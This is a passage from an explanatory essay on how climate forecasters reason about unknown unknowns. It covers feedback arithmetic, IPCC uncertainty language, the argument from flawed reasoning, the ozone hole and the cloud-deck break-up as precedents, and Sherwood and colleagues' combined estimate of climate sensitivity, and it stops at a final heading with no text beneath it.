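# Unknown unknowns in climate forecasting: how to reason about predictions that take decades to test

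## What a long-range climate forecast claims, and what it can leave out

A long-range climate forecast is an estimate of how the Earth's climate will change over decades or centuries if people emit greenhouse gases at a stated rate. Climate scientists usually call it a projection because it depends on that assumption about emissions. The best-known projections appear in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body whose authors periodically assess the published research. Its last complete report on the physical science came out in 2021, and the IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of the first draft of the next report for August to October 2026.

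Nobody can fully check a forecast for 2100 until about 2100, so forecasters state ranges and degrees of confidence while most of the evidence is still to come. They can put a margin of error on each process in the calculation. It is much less clear how they should account for processes nobody has thought of, which is a problem in the theory of knowledge. Their range may be too narrow if they ignore such processes, but allowing for every possibility would make it too wide to be a useful forecast.

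A long-range climate forecast is basically an accounting of energy, and it doesn't try to follow individual storms. This is why people can forecast the climate of 2100 even though Quanta Magazine's *The Climate Change Paradox* (2025) calls anticipating the weather more than a week or two ahead "a fool's errand".

### The energy budget

Averaged over the globe, about 340 watts of sunlight reach each square metre of the Earth. The planet reflects about 100 of them and radiates about 239 back to space as heat (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021, *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the IPCC report). The difference, roughly 0.7 watts allowing for rounding, is the energy imbalance, N. In a steady climate, N averages about zero.

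A forcing, F, is a change in this budget that comes from outside the climate system, such as added carbon dioxide or the haze from a volcano. The planet then warms or cools, and the change in temperature alters the budget again. A warmer Earth radiates more heat, which pushes the imbalance back towards zero. Other responses work the opposite way: warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and melting snow uncovers darker ground. Each of these responses is a feedback. Their sum is the net feedback λ, in watts per square metre per degree of warming, and the accounts look like this:

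N = F + λΔT

Here ΔT is the warming since the forcing began. In a stable climate λ is negative, so warming shrinks the imbalance. (Forster and colleagues write α where others write λ; the field has no standard notation.) Climate sensitivity is the long-term warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and it follows from setting N to zero:

sensitivity = −F(2×CO2)/λ

By the IPCC's figures, doubling carbon dioxide gives a forcing of 3.93 W/m², and the individually studied feedbacks add up to a λ of −1.16. At the moment of doubling, before any warming, N is 3.93. It falls to 2.77 after one degree of warming, 1.61 after two and 0.45 after three, and reaches zero at 3.93/1.16, or about 3.4°C. The IPCC's best estimate is a little lower, 3°C with a very likely range of 2 to 5°C, because the IPCC also weighed other evidence.

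Forster and colleagues give λ a range of −1.81 to −0.51, centred on −1.16. In the formula, those two ends give sensitivities of 2.2°C and 7.7°C. Because the formula divides by λ, a symmetrical uncertainty in the feedbacks becomes a lopsided uncertainty in the warming, extending much further above the central estimate than below it.

The formula also treats λ as fixed, whereas the IPCC expects feedbacks to become less stabilising over the decades as the pattern of surface warming shifts. The definition of sensitivity deliberately excludes some effects, including the slow response of the ice sheets and any feedback through which warming adds carbon dioxide to the air. The headline number can therefore omit effects that forecasters already know about.

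### Known and unknown unknowns

Clouds are the standard example of a known unknown, an effect that forecasters know to include but have measured poorly. They reflect sunlight and also trap heat, and both effects change as the planet warms. Forster and colleagues put the cloud feedback at 0.42 W/m² per degree, with a range from −0.10 to 0.94, and it contributes more than any other feedback to the uncertainty in λ. If the cloud feedback is at the top of its range and everything else in the worked example stays the same, λ becomes −0.64 and the sensitivity is 6.1°C. At the bottom of the range, the sensitivity is 2.3°C. This uncertainty is large, but researchers can work on reducing it, and they cut the range for clouds by about half between the IPCC's 2013 and 2021 reports.

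Suppose there is an unknown unknown, a feedback of +0.3 that nobody has identified. The sum of −1.16 omits it, and so does the sum's margin of error, because scientists calculated that margin from the feedbacks on the list. The true λ would be −0.86 and the true sensitivity about 4.6°C. If the missing feedback were −0.3, the sensitivity would be 2.7°C. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a missing positive feedback raises the sensitivity more than a missing negative one of the same size lowers it.

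Omitting an unidentified feedback makes an estimate unreliable if the estimate is built by adding up separate parts of the climate system. But an estimate based on the behaviour of the whole planet, such as its warming so far, already includes whatever effect that feedback has had.

### Where the errors come from

Future emissions are the most obvious source of error, though in a sense not a scientific one, because they depend on what societies choose. The IPCC uses several emissions scenarios and does not say how likely each is. Chen, Rojas and colleagues (2021) note in *Framing, Context and Methods*, the opening chapter of the IPCC report, that the scenarios' warming projections still overlap in the middle of this century. The slowest-warming simulation under very high emissions warms less by then than the fastest-warming one under very low emissions. By the end of the century, the choice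 of scenario has the largest effect on projected warming.

The parameters, the numbers inside the equations, are also uncertain. They include cloud feedback and the forcing from aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air that mostly cool the planet. The estimate for aerosol forcing since 1750 is −1.1 W/m², with a range from −1.7 to −0.4. Better measurements can narrow such ranges, but they can do little about internal variability, the fluctuations that the climate produces by itself, such as El Niño. Scientists estimate the size of these fluctuations by running the same model many times from slightly different starting points, a set of runs known as an ensemble. Internal variability is small for global temperature but can be large for a single region. Chen and colleagues show two runs of the same model, with the same emissions, whose average temperatures for northern South America in 2081–2100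 differ by 1°C.

Uncertainty about a model's structure is harder to assess. A model may have the wrong equations, or may lack a process that its builders know about but cannot yet represent. The usual check, comparing many models, is weak. Chen and colleagues warn that the spread between models may not cover the full uncertainty, because the models are not independent, cannot resolve small features and do not fully represent slow processes or tipping points. The spread can also be too wide. In the latest generation of models, climate sensitivity varied more than the IPCC considered credible after weighing the other evidence.

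The last omissions are processes that nobody has listed. *Potential Surprises* (Kopp, Hayhoe and colleagues, 2017), a chapter of a United States government assessment, sorts feedbacks and large shifts in the climate into those that scientists can quantify, those that they can identify but not quantify, and some that are "probably still unknown". No ensemble samples that last group. A modeller who leaves out ice-sheet dynamics knows that something is missing, but nobody knows that these processes are.

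Any of these errors can produce a surprise, meaning an outcome outside the range forecasters stated. So a surprise alone is not evidence of an unknown unknown. Chen and colleagues' examples of surprises include a series of major volcanic eruptions and a nuclear war, both of which were already known possibilities.

### Why the test is slow

Researchers can enrol more patients in a drug trial, but they have only one Earth and cannot rerun the twentieth century without coal. The ocean also makes climate forecasts slow to test, because it takes up 91% of the energy that the Earth is gaining, so surface warming lags well behind the forcing. If carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year, it would double in 70 years. Forster and colleagues' best estimate of the warming by then is 1.8°C, and it would take centuries to reach the eventual 3°C.

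The third difficulty is the most awkward for anyone who wants to trust a track record, because the forecasts concern conditions that no one has observed with instruments, and success in the old conditions may not carry over. Arias, Bellouin and colleagues (2021), in the *Technical Summary* of the same report, describe key climate indicators as increasingly at levels unseen in centuries to millennia. According to Forster and colleagues, for example, warming to date gives a firm lower limit on sensitivity but cannot by itself give an upper one, because the feedbacks may change.

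Partial tests exist. For 1971 to 2018, the IPCC compared the energy the planet should have gained, given the forcing and the response, with the energy it did gain. The expected gain was 340 zettajoules (a zettajoule is 10²¹ joules) and the observed gain was 284. These agree fairly well, but the uncertainty in the forcing alone gives the expected gain a range of 47 to 662 zettajoules, and an unlisted effect of moderate size could go unnoticed within that range.

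### How the IPCC expresses doubt

IPCC reports express uncertainty on two scales. Confidence is a qualitative judgement, from very low to very high, of how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. Likelihood is a probability, and each term covers a range. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. "Unlikely" means at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. "About as likely as not" means between 33% and 66%.

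The authors believe a "very likely range" has a 90% chance of containing the true value, so about one such range in ten should miss even if they judge perfectly. They normally attach likelihoods only to findings in which they have high or very high confidence. The upper end of the range for climate sensitivity, 5°C, is an exception because they have only medium confidence in it, less than they have in the lower end.

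Chen and colleagues cite a survey with 10,792 responses from 24 countries in which lay people read high likelihoods as lower than intended and low ones as higher. Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both*, noted that the IPCC had not updated its uncertainty framework since 2010, although critics found the distinctions between its scales unclear. The bigger gap for long-range forecasts is that the framework has no term for deep uncertainty, where experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities.

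The IPCC partly fills that gap with a separate category, "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes", which covers events whose probability is "low or not well known". A low probability is different from a poorly known one. In the draft workshop report attached to the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026), scientists who met in Paris in November 2025 argue that "low likelihood" wrongly implies that someone has assessed the likelihood and found it low. They would prefer the term "High Impact Potential" for events whose probability is not well known but whose effects would be severe. This is the participants' view and not yet IPCC policy.

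### What "ruled out" can mean

People who argue about whether forecasters may rule something out often mean different things. They could mean warming outside the assessed range, a physical effect that the models lack, or a route from warming to catastrophe that nobody has modelled.

Evidence against one of these may not count against the others. Warming could pass 5°C without any new physics if the effect of clouds turned out to be at the far end of its estimated range. A new effect could be real but too small to matter, or another effect could cancel it. Catastrophe also doesn't require unusual warming, because harm depends partly on who is exposed and how well they cope. For example, the Paris participants mention heat and drought hitting several major grain regions at once and disrupting the food system. That could happen even if climate sensitivity were known to be exactly 3°C.

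"Cannot be ruled out" is just as ambiguous. Its weakest meaning is that something is logically possible, which is true of almost anything, including a sharp and permanent global cooling next year. It can also mean that the probability is above zero, which adds little because careful forecasters almost never give a probability of zero. A stronger meaning is that the probability is above some negligible level, in which case the speaker should say what that level is. The strongest is that the possibility is worth acting on, which depends on its probability, the size of the harm and the cost of precautions.

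The scientific reports switch between these readings. Forster and colleagues write that all lines of evidence help rule out a sensitivity below 1.5°C, and they call a higher value virtually certain. On their scale, that leaves up to a 1% chance of a value below 1.5°C, so by "rule out" they mean that the probability is negligible. When they add that it is not currently possible to rule out values above 5°C, they presumably mean that the probability of such values is not negligible. Kopp and colleagues say with very high confidence that changes outside the range of the climate models cannot be ruled out, but they give no probability. They are confident that the models are incomplete, which is much easier to establish than how far wrong the models are.

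There are four competing positions on how to treat the unlisted effect. The first is that forecasters must leave room for a large effect that nobody has identified, because their knowledge of the system is plainly incomplete. Kopp and colleagues come close to this position. The second is that independent evidence from past climates, measured warming and cloud physics already limits how large any such effect can be, whether or not anyone has identified it. The third is that the unknown matters but should not be given a single probability, because nobody has a model or a record from which to derive one. The fourth is that undiscovered causes are already at work and make the forecasts of warming too high.

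## The case for leaving room for an effect nobody has thought of

Kopp and colleagues argue that climate models lack at least one process crucial to future warming, and probably more than one, because the models get warm periods in the Earth's distant past wrong. In the early Eocene, 56 to 48 million years ago, the planet was about 14°C warmer than before industrialisation, and the air held roughly 1,400 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Models could reproduce that warmth, along with the unusually mild poles, only with two to five times as much carbon dioxide as the geological evidence indicates.

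That inference is somewhat weaker than it was in 2017. In 2019 the climate scientist Jiang Zhu and colleagues came much closer to reproducing Eocene temperatures with a newer model and a realistic amount of carbon dioxide, mainly because the model treated clouds differently. So at least part of the gap seems to have come from clouds, which were already on the list.

The philosopher Toby Ord applies similar reasoning to catastrophe. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, he finds only two known ways in which climate change could directly end civilisation. One is a runaway greenhouse, in which the oceans evaporate, and the other is a moist greenhouse, which is less extreme but might still add about 40°C of warming. Both look very unlikely. According to *The Runaway Greenhouse* (2012), a review of the physics, almost all lines of evidence suggest that carbon dioxide cannot trigger the full runaway,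 but scientists understand hot, steamy atmospheres too poorly to rule out a much warmer climate.

Ord argues that a lack of known mechanisms doesn't rule out unknown ones. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (*#72*), he estimated about a 1 in 1,000 chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change this century, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He said most of that risk came from mechanisms he could not name.

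Ord's precedent is nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. Nuclear weapons existed from 1945, but nobody described nuclear winter until 1982–83, after research on other planets' atmospheres suggested the idea. Ord thinks people were right to worry before then that a nuclear war might end humanity. Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, notes that early estimates of up to 35°C of cooling have come down to around 10°C.

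Ord can put an upper limit on the risk of human extinction from natural dangers, including undiscovered ones. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had posed a 1% risk of extinction per century, the chance of lasting this long would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion. The real risk must therefore be much lower, whatever the dangers are. But humans have never lived through greenhouse warming on this scale, so their survival is much weaker evidence about the risk it poses.

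### The chance that the argument is flawed

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) puts this reasoning into mathematical form. Suppose a report calculates the probability of an outcome X. The calculation assumes that the report's argument is sound, an assumption the paper labels A. The report therefore gives P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true, but its readers want to know P(X), the probability of X whether or not A is true.

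The argument is either sound or not, so X can come about in two ways that exclude each other:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. That turns the equation into:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose scientists calculate a 1 in 1,000 chance of some disastrous level of warming. There is a 1 in 50 chance that their argument has a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of disaster is 1 in 20. The chance that the argument is sound and disaster happens is 0.98 × 0.001, or 0.00098. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster happens is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.001. The total is about 1 in 500, or roughly twice the calculated figure.

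If the scientists had calculated 1 in a million instead, the first term would fall almost to zero and the second would stay at 0.001. The total would be about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the calculated figure. Better calculations of the same kind can't reduce the total below 0.001. Lowering it further would require showing that a flaw is less likely or would matter less.

Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary probabilities, a flaw could just as well mean that the danger is smaller than calculated. But they argue that when the calculated figure is close to zero, practically any other value is higher. The formula therefore supports caution about outcomes that scientists consider extremely unlikely, and gives no reason to think that the central estimate of 3°C for climate sensitivity is too low.

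This argument could itself be wrong, and the same reasoning can take that into account. In their example, Ord and colleagues start from a reported risk of 1 in a billion and arrive at 1 in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and readers should use the reported risk, the estimate is still about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported risk.

"Probing the Improbable" (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) divides flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. A bug in a climate model's code is an error of calculation, while a missing feedback is usually an error in the model. The paper's example of a model error is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The bomb's designers understood the physics but left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

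Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age is an example of an error of theory. He calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but he did not know that radioactivity heats the interior. Geophysicists now blame his error more on his assumption that heat moves through the interior only by conduction, so it is a weaker example of an unknown effect than it first appears.

The formula follows from the axioms of probability, but its inputs are much less secure. The least secure is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have "very little idea" what value to give it. If it is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 20, the total chance of disaster in the second example falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 48,000.

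The two inputs, the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw, also depend on each other. A reader who counts every slip as a flaw will find many, but most won't change the conclusion, so the chance of disaster given a flaw must be lower. It would be a mistake to estimate the first chance using a broad definition of "flaw" and the second using a narrow one.

### The catch-all hypothesis

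A forecaster who uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, needs a complete list of possible explanations. The forecaster can complete the list by adding "none of the above", which philosophers of science call the catch-all hypothesis.

Bayes' rule also requires a likelihood for every entry, meaning how probable the evidence would be if that entry were true. A weak cloud feedback and a strong one each imply something about how much the planet should have warmed by now. The catch-all doesn't, because it covers unknown effects that warm the planet, others that cool it, and others that will not show up until 2080.

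Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% probability to a weak cloud feedback, 30% to a strong one and 10% to the catch-all. The warming observed so far has a likelihood of 0.5 if the feedback is weak and 0.1 if it is strong. Multiplying gives weights of 0.30 and 0.03, so a weak feedback is now ten times as probable as a strong one, whatever the catch-all predicts. But the catch-all's updated probability depends on a likelihood the forecaster has to make up. A likelihood of 0.1 puts the catch-all at about 3%, and a likelihood of 0.9 puts it at about 21%.

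The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed in 1990 that scientists avoid the problem by comparing the listed hypotheses only with each other. That is reasonable advice for choosing between theories, but it helps less with estimating how likely 5°C of warming is, because that requires an absolute probability.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford gives a reason to leave room for explanations nobody has thought of in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the truth is among the candidates they considered. Stanford argues that in the history of science it often wasn't, and he calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Charles Darwin, for example, supposed that parents' bodies produce the particles that shape their children. He apparently never considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed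 from the same inherited material. That idea fitted the evidence Darwin had, and later biologists adopted a version of it. Stanford finds similar gaps in the theories of Darwin's successors and concludes that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too.

Some critics reply that far more scientists are now searching for alternatives. Stanford answers that peer review and competition for grants may make them search more cautiously.

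Stanford's argument is mainly about fundamental theories, and a new theory can replace an old one without changing most of its predictions. Genetics overturned Darwin's account of heredity, but tall parents still tend to have tall children. I think this limit matters more for climate forecasting, because an unconceived alternative threatens a forecast only if it fits the measurements made so far and then differs greatly from the forecast.

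### The ozone hole

The Antarctic ozone hole was an effect nobody had thought of. Until the 1970s chemists regarded chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, as inert. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland showed that ultraviolet light breaks CFCs apart high in the atmosphere, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. Modellers added this chemistry to their calculations, and by the early 1980s they expected the world to lose a few per cent of its ozone over many decades, with the greatest chemical loss about 40 kilometres up.

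In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about a third since the late 1960s. They found the loss in ground-based measurements that went back to the 1950s. An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but the software that processed its data flagged them as probable errors.

The models had included only reactions between gases. In the Antarctic winter, the stratosphere becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form. Two fairly harmless chlorine compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, react on the surfaces of the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the gas, and the chlorine destroys most of the ozone in a layer roughly 15 to 20 kilometres up. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed these surface reactions in 1986, and measurements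 from aircraft in 1987 confirmed that chlorine was destroying the ozone.

Kopp and colleagues describe ozone depletion as an unknown unknown that quickly became known, though it involved two unknowns. Before 1974 nobody had listed CFCs as a threat to ozone, and for another decade models of ozone loss lacked the reactions that made it severe over Antarctica. Widening the margin of error on each reaction already in the models would not have produced a forecast of an ozone hole.

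However, the modellers had correctly identified the chemicals responsible, and soon after the ozone loss became large, routine measurements showed that the models had left something out. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals. Measurements might not reveal a missing climate effect as promptly if it appears only at temperatures the Earth has yet to reach.

### The break-up of cloud decks

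A possible effect of that sort turned up in 2019. Stratocumulus clouds form low, often unbroken sheets off coasts such as those of California and Peru. They cover about 20% of the tropical ocean, according to CliMA's *FAQ* (2019), and cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Global climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes far too large to capture the turbulence inside these clouds. In *Possible climate transitions from breakup of stratocumulus decks under greenhouse warming*, Schneider, Kaul and Pressel instead simulated a small patch of cloud in fine detail and raised the carbon dioxide level.

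The top of a cloud deck cools by radiating heat upwards. The cooled air sinks, and the resulting turbulence draws up moisture from the sea, which maintains the cloud. More carbon dioxide and water vapour overhead reduce the cooling, so the turbulence weakens. In the simulations, the deck broke up into scattered clouds when carbon dioxide rose above 1,200 ppm. The extra sunlight reaching the surface then warmed the world by about 8°C, on top of the warming from the carbon dioxide.

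The change was also hard to reverse. Salazar and Tziperman (2023) note that in the 2019 simulations, both the intact deck and the scattered clouds were possible at carbon dioxide levels between about 300 and 1,200 ppm. Once the deck had gone, carbon dioxide had to fall far below 1,200 ppm before the deck returned.

In Caltech's *High CO2 Levels Can Destabilize Marine Layer Clouds*, Schneider called the result evidence of "a blind spot in climate modeling". It shows how forecasters can miss an effect that is part of one they already consider. They had considered low clouds for decades, but they described the clouds' response in watts per degree, which suits a gradual change but not a sudden collapse.

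The main criticism is that the simulations use one patch of cloud to represent a large part of the planet. Schneider and colleagues used simplified equations for the wider circulation of the atmosphere, which affects whether the clouds survive. The threshold of 1,200 ppm and the global figure of 8°C are therefore uncertain. The threshold is also more than four times the pre-industrial level of carbon dioxide, and only very high emissions would reach it by about 2100. The simulations show that a large effect consistent with known physics can be missing from the standard models, but they don't show that this one will happen.

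### Probabilities without evidence

David Thorstad, a philosopher who has used Ord's climate estimate as a case study in exaggerated risk, objects to how such arguments get their numbers. In debates about the distant future, he sees people make a strong claim, offer little evidence for it, and then say that it surely deserves a probability of at least 1%, which is enough to matter when the stakes are high.

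Thorstad replies that anyone can invent such claims. Someone could claim, for example, that everybody in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. Nobody can refute this, but he would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. There are countless strong claims about the future, and most are incompatible with each other. The probabilities of incompatible claims cannot add up to more than 1, so most of them must be tiny. In Thorstad's view, a strong claim starts with a negligible probability, and anyone who wants to give it a higher one has to supply the evidence.

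In the case of climate, the objection is that the "1 in 20" in the worked example had no basis. The same objection applies to most of Ord's 1 in 1,000.

Defenders of the argument can say that "some important effect is missing" is a much broader claim than the one about carols. It is true if any one of many possible effects is real, so its probability includes theirs. Evidence also supports it, including the ozone hole and the trouble models have had with warm climates. And a forecaster who declines to give the missing effect any probability will in practice treat it as zero, which is also a strong claim.

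Ord and colleagues consider a related worry, that their reasoning would rule out even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They reply that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. The possibilities balance less evenly for greenhouse gases, because the more people emit, the further the climate moves from the conditions human societies have experienced.

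This reply works for the broad claim, but a warning also requires that the missing effect be large, that it add to the warming or the harm, and that nothing else cancel it. Each condition lowers the probability, and the ozone hole is little help in estimating by how much. People also remember the ozone hole because the models failed there, so it can't show how often models fail in general.

Baum argues that people should treat climate change as a global catastrophic risk until someone shows that it isn't, because greater uncertainty usually puts more of the possible outcomes past the threshold for catastrophe. If harm follows a bell curve and catastrophe begins two standard deviations above the average, the chance of catastrophe is 2.3%. If the standard deviation grows by half while the average and the threshold stay the same, the chance rises to about 9%.

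The reasoning is sound if the added uncertainty lies on the harmful side, though Baum acknowledges that it may not. But a forecaster can't use this reasoning to work out how much wider to make the curve. Thorstad's rule has the opposite weakness. An atmospheric chemist who followed it in 1984 would have given a negligible probability to a specific effect that was already under way.

### How large the remaining probability is

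Published estimates of the existential risk from climate change differ widely. John Halstead, who wrote a book-length report on the subject, puts the indirect risk at around 1 in 100,000, and *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* endorses his conclusion that the risk is negligible. Ord's figure is a hundred times higher. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his caveat that his estimates are meant to show only "the right order of magnitude", but his figure and Halstead's differ by two orders of magnitude.

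In the formula, a small chance of a flawed argument can produce that gap. Suppose the calculated risk is Halstead's 1 in 100,000, and there is a 1 in 50 chance that his argument has a serious flaw. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is 1 in 20, the total is about 1 in 1,000, which is Ord's figure. If that chance is instead 1 in 1,000, the total is about 1 in 34,000. People who agree on every published finding about the climate could still disagree about the chance of catastrophe given a flaw.

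New evidence can change the estimate, though it mostly concerns the effects already listed. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord argues that the existential risk from climate change has fallen since he wrote his book. The world is no longer heading for the highest of the standard emissions scenarios, and the IPCC has narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Both changes make extreme warming less likely. They also reduce the risk from unknown mechanisms if those are more likely to appear in a hotter world. That is plausible, but it is again a judgement about something nobody has identified.

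A more direct way to reduce the remaining probability is to find a second argument that does not share the flaws of the first. Suppose each argument has a 1 in 50 chance of a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster is 1 in 20 if both fail. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 2,500, and the second term of the formula falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50,000. But if there is a 1 in 500 chance that a single mistake undermines both, that term cannot fall below 1 in 10,000. So the room a forecaster must leave depends largely on whether the separate lines of evidence about the climate could all be wrong for the same reason.

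## The case that independent evidence already limits undiscovered effects

The Earth's temperature response reflects all feedbacks, including unidentified ones. If scientists know how large a forcing was and how much the temperature changed, they can calculate the net feedback λ without identifying each part. A large missing feedback should then appear as a gap between λ and the sum of the known feedbacks, so this comparison can limit the size of undiscovered effects.

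The last ice age shows how this works. About 20,000 years ago the planet was roughly 5°C colder than before industrialisation, with a margin of error of 1°C, according to Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*. They estimate the forcing at −8.43 W/m², mostly from ice sheets, which reflect sunlight, and from lower levels of greenhouse gases. With their central values filled in, their equation for the ice age is:

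F + (λ/1.06)ΔT + 0.05ΔT² = 0

The 1.06 allows for slow responses, and the last term makes the feedbacks more stabilising in a colder climate. If λ is −1.16, the IPCC's sum of the known feedbacks, the equation gives a cooling of 6.0°C. Adding the hypothetical missing feedback of +0.3 from the earlier example would change λ to −0.86 and the cooling to 7.2°C. Fossils and sediments from the time would reflect the extra cold even if nobody knew its cause.

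But the ice age alone can't reveal a feedback of that size, because the forcing has a margin of error of 2 W/m², and a forcing that much stronger would also cause 7.2°C of cooling without any missing feedback. The case for confidence therefore needs several estimates with different sources of error.

### Three lines of evidence

Sherwood and 24 other climate scientists used three lines of evidence: the physics of individual feedbacks, warming since the nineteenth century, and past climates.

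The estimate of λ from physical evidence is the sum of the extra heat that a warmer planet radiates and the effects of water vapour, clouds, snow and ice, the stratosphere and atmospheric chemistry. The total is −1.30, with a standard deviation of 0.44, which gives a median sensitivity of 3.1°C and a 66% range of 2.3 to 4.6°C.

A missing feedback would weaken this line of evidence most, and the group looked for one in satellite measurements. Satellites record how the planet's total radiation changes between warm and cool years. Clouds respond to temperature within days, so these changes should trigger every fast cloud feedback, including any the group had not listed. The best studies found a λ between −1.13 and −1.25, close to the sum of the individual feedbacks.

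The satellite check is weaker than that agreement suggests. In one analysis, adding two years of data changed the estimate of λ from −1.18 (2001–2013) to −0.27 (2001–2015). Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.5, and Sherwood and colleagues consider the two compatible. They reasoned that the risk of a missing feedback should widen their range and that the satellite evidence should narrow it. They judged that these two effects roughly cancel and left the range unchanged, though they acknowledged that both are hard to quantify.

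The second line of evidence is the warming already measured. Between 1861–1880 and 2006–2018, the planet warmed by 1.03°C, the forcing grew by about 1.83 W/m² and the energy imbalance grew by 0.6 W/m². The planet was therefore losing an extra 1.23 W/m² in response to the warming, or 1.19 W/m² per degree. A doubling of carbon dioxide gives a forcing of about 4.0 W/m² in these calculations, so the sensitivity would be 4.0/1.19, or roughly 3.3°C. The best fit to the evidence is lower, at 2.5°C, because the uncertainty about aerosols is lopsided.

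The group then raised that figure to 3.8°C because of where the ocean has warmed. So far the western tropical Pacific has warmed more than the east. Warmth in the west spreads through the upper air of the tropics, which helps low clouds form elsewhere and lets more heat escape to space. Warmth in the east thins low clouds and lets less heat escape. Climate scientists call this dependence on location the pattern effect. The group expects the east to catch up eventually, which would make the feedbacks less stabilising than they have been.

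After this correction, the measured warming is strong evidence against a sensitivity below 2°C but doesn't rule out even 20°C. Past climates provide stronger evidence against high values. For the ice age, the simplest calculation gives a sensitivity of 5 × 4.0/8.43, or 2.4°C, and the full equation gives a best fit of 2.5°C. A sensitivity of 6°C would require an ice age about 7°C colder than the pre-industrial climate, which is at the extreme end of the estimates. Ice sheets and the other influences besides carbon dioxide would also need to have had less than half their estimated effect.

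The group's other past climate is a warm period in the Pliocene, about 3 million years ago, when the planet was about 3°C warmer than before industrialisation and the air held about 375 ppm of carbon dioxide. This period gives a best fit of 3.2°C. The estimates from the two periods have largely separate sources of error. Researchers measure ice-age carbon dioxide directly in air bubbles trapped in Antarctic ice, but infer Pliocene levels from the chemistry of fossil shells. The large northern ice sheets, which cause much of the uncertainty about the ice age, had not yet formed in the Pliocene.

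### Combining the lines

Bayes' rule combines the evidence by multiplication. In approximate form, the calculation is:

p(λ | all evidence) ∝ p(λ | physics) × p(warming | λ) × p(past climates | λ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term is the probability of each value of λ given the physical evidence. The other two are the likelihoods of the measured warming and of the past climates. A value of λ keeps a high probability only if all three terms are reasonably high.

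Several weak pieces of evidence can therefore combine into strong evidence. If the best-fitting sensitivity in each period scores 1, a sensitivity of 6°C scores about 0.35 on the ice age and 0.4 on the Pliocene. Neither score is low enough to dismiss 6°C on its own, but their product is 0.14.

Multiplying is valid only if the errors are independent. Sherwood and colleagues explain this with a thermometer whose typical error is 2°C. If a second thermometer of a different kind gives the same reading, the typical error of the combined result falls to 1.4°C. Reading the first thermometer again adds nothing, because the error will be the same. The benefit of a second thermometer from the same manufacturer might be anywhere between these two cases.

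Assuming independence, the group arrived at a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9°C and a 90% range of 2.3 to 4.7°C. They then repeated the calculation with different assumptions and with whole lines of evidence removed:

| Calculation | 66% range (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| All sensitivities up to 20°C equally probable at the start | 2.8–4.5 | 2.4–5.7 |
| Without the measured warming | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
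| Without the ice age | 2.6–4.1 | 2.3–5.1 |
| Without the Pliocene | 2.5–4.0 | 2.2–5.1 |
| Without either past climate | 2.6–4.6 | 2.2–6.4 |
| Without the physics of feedbacks | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
| Extreme errors more probable | 2.5–4.0 | 2.2–4.9 |

These tests are a rough way of allowing for unknown unknowns. If some undiscovered error made the ice-age evidence worthless, the correct range would be the one calculated without it, which is only slightly wider. The group concluded from the tests it considered plausible that the 66% range stays within 2.3 to 4.5°C and the 90% range within 2.0 to 5.7°C.

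The upper limit is less secure than the lower one. Leaving out the evidence from both past climates raises it from 4.7 to 6.4°C. It also depends on what the forecaster assumes before seeing any evidence. The main calculation starts by treating all values of each feedback as equally probable. Treating all sensitivities as equally probable instead raises the upper limit to 5.7°C, and also leaving out the evidence from physics raises it to 6.9°C. The group rejected this last result as too extreme, because accepting it would mean dismissing much of what scientists know about how the climate works. In a summary on the website Skeptical Science, they put the chance of a long-term sensitivity above 4.5°C at 6 to 18%.

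### What the IPCC decided about unknown unknowns

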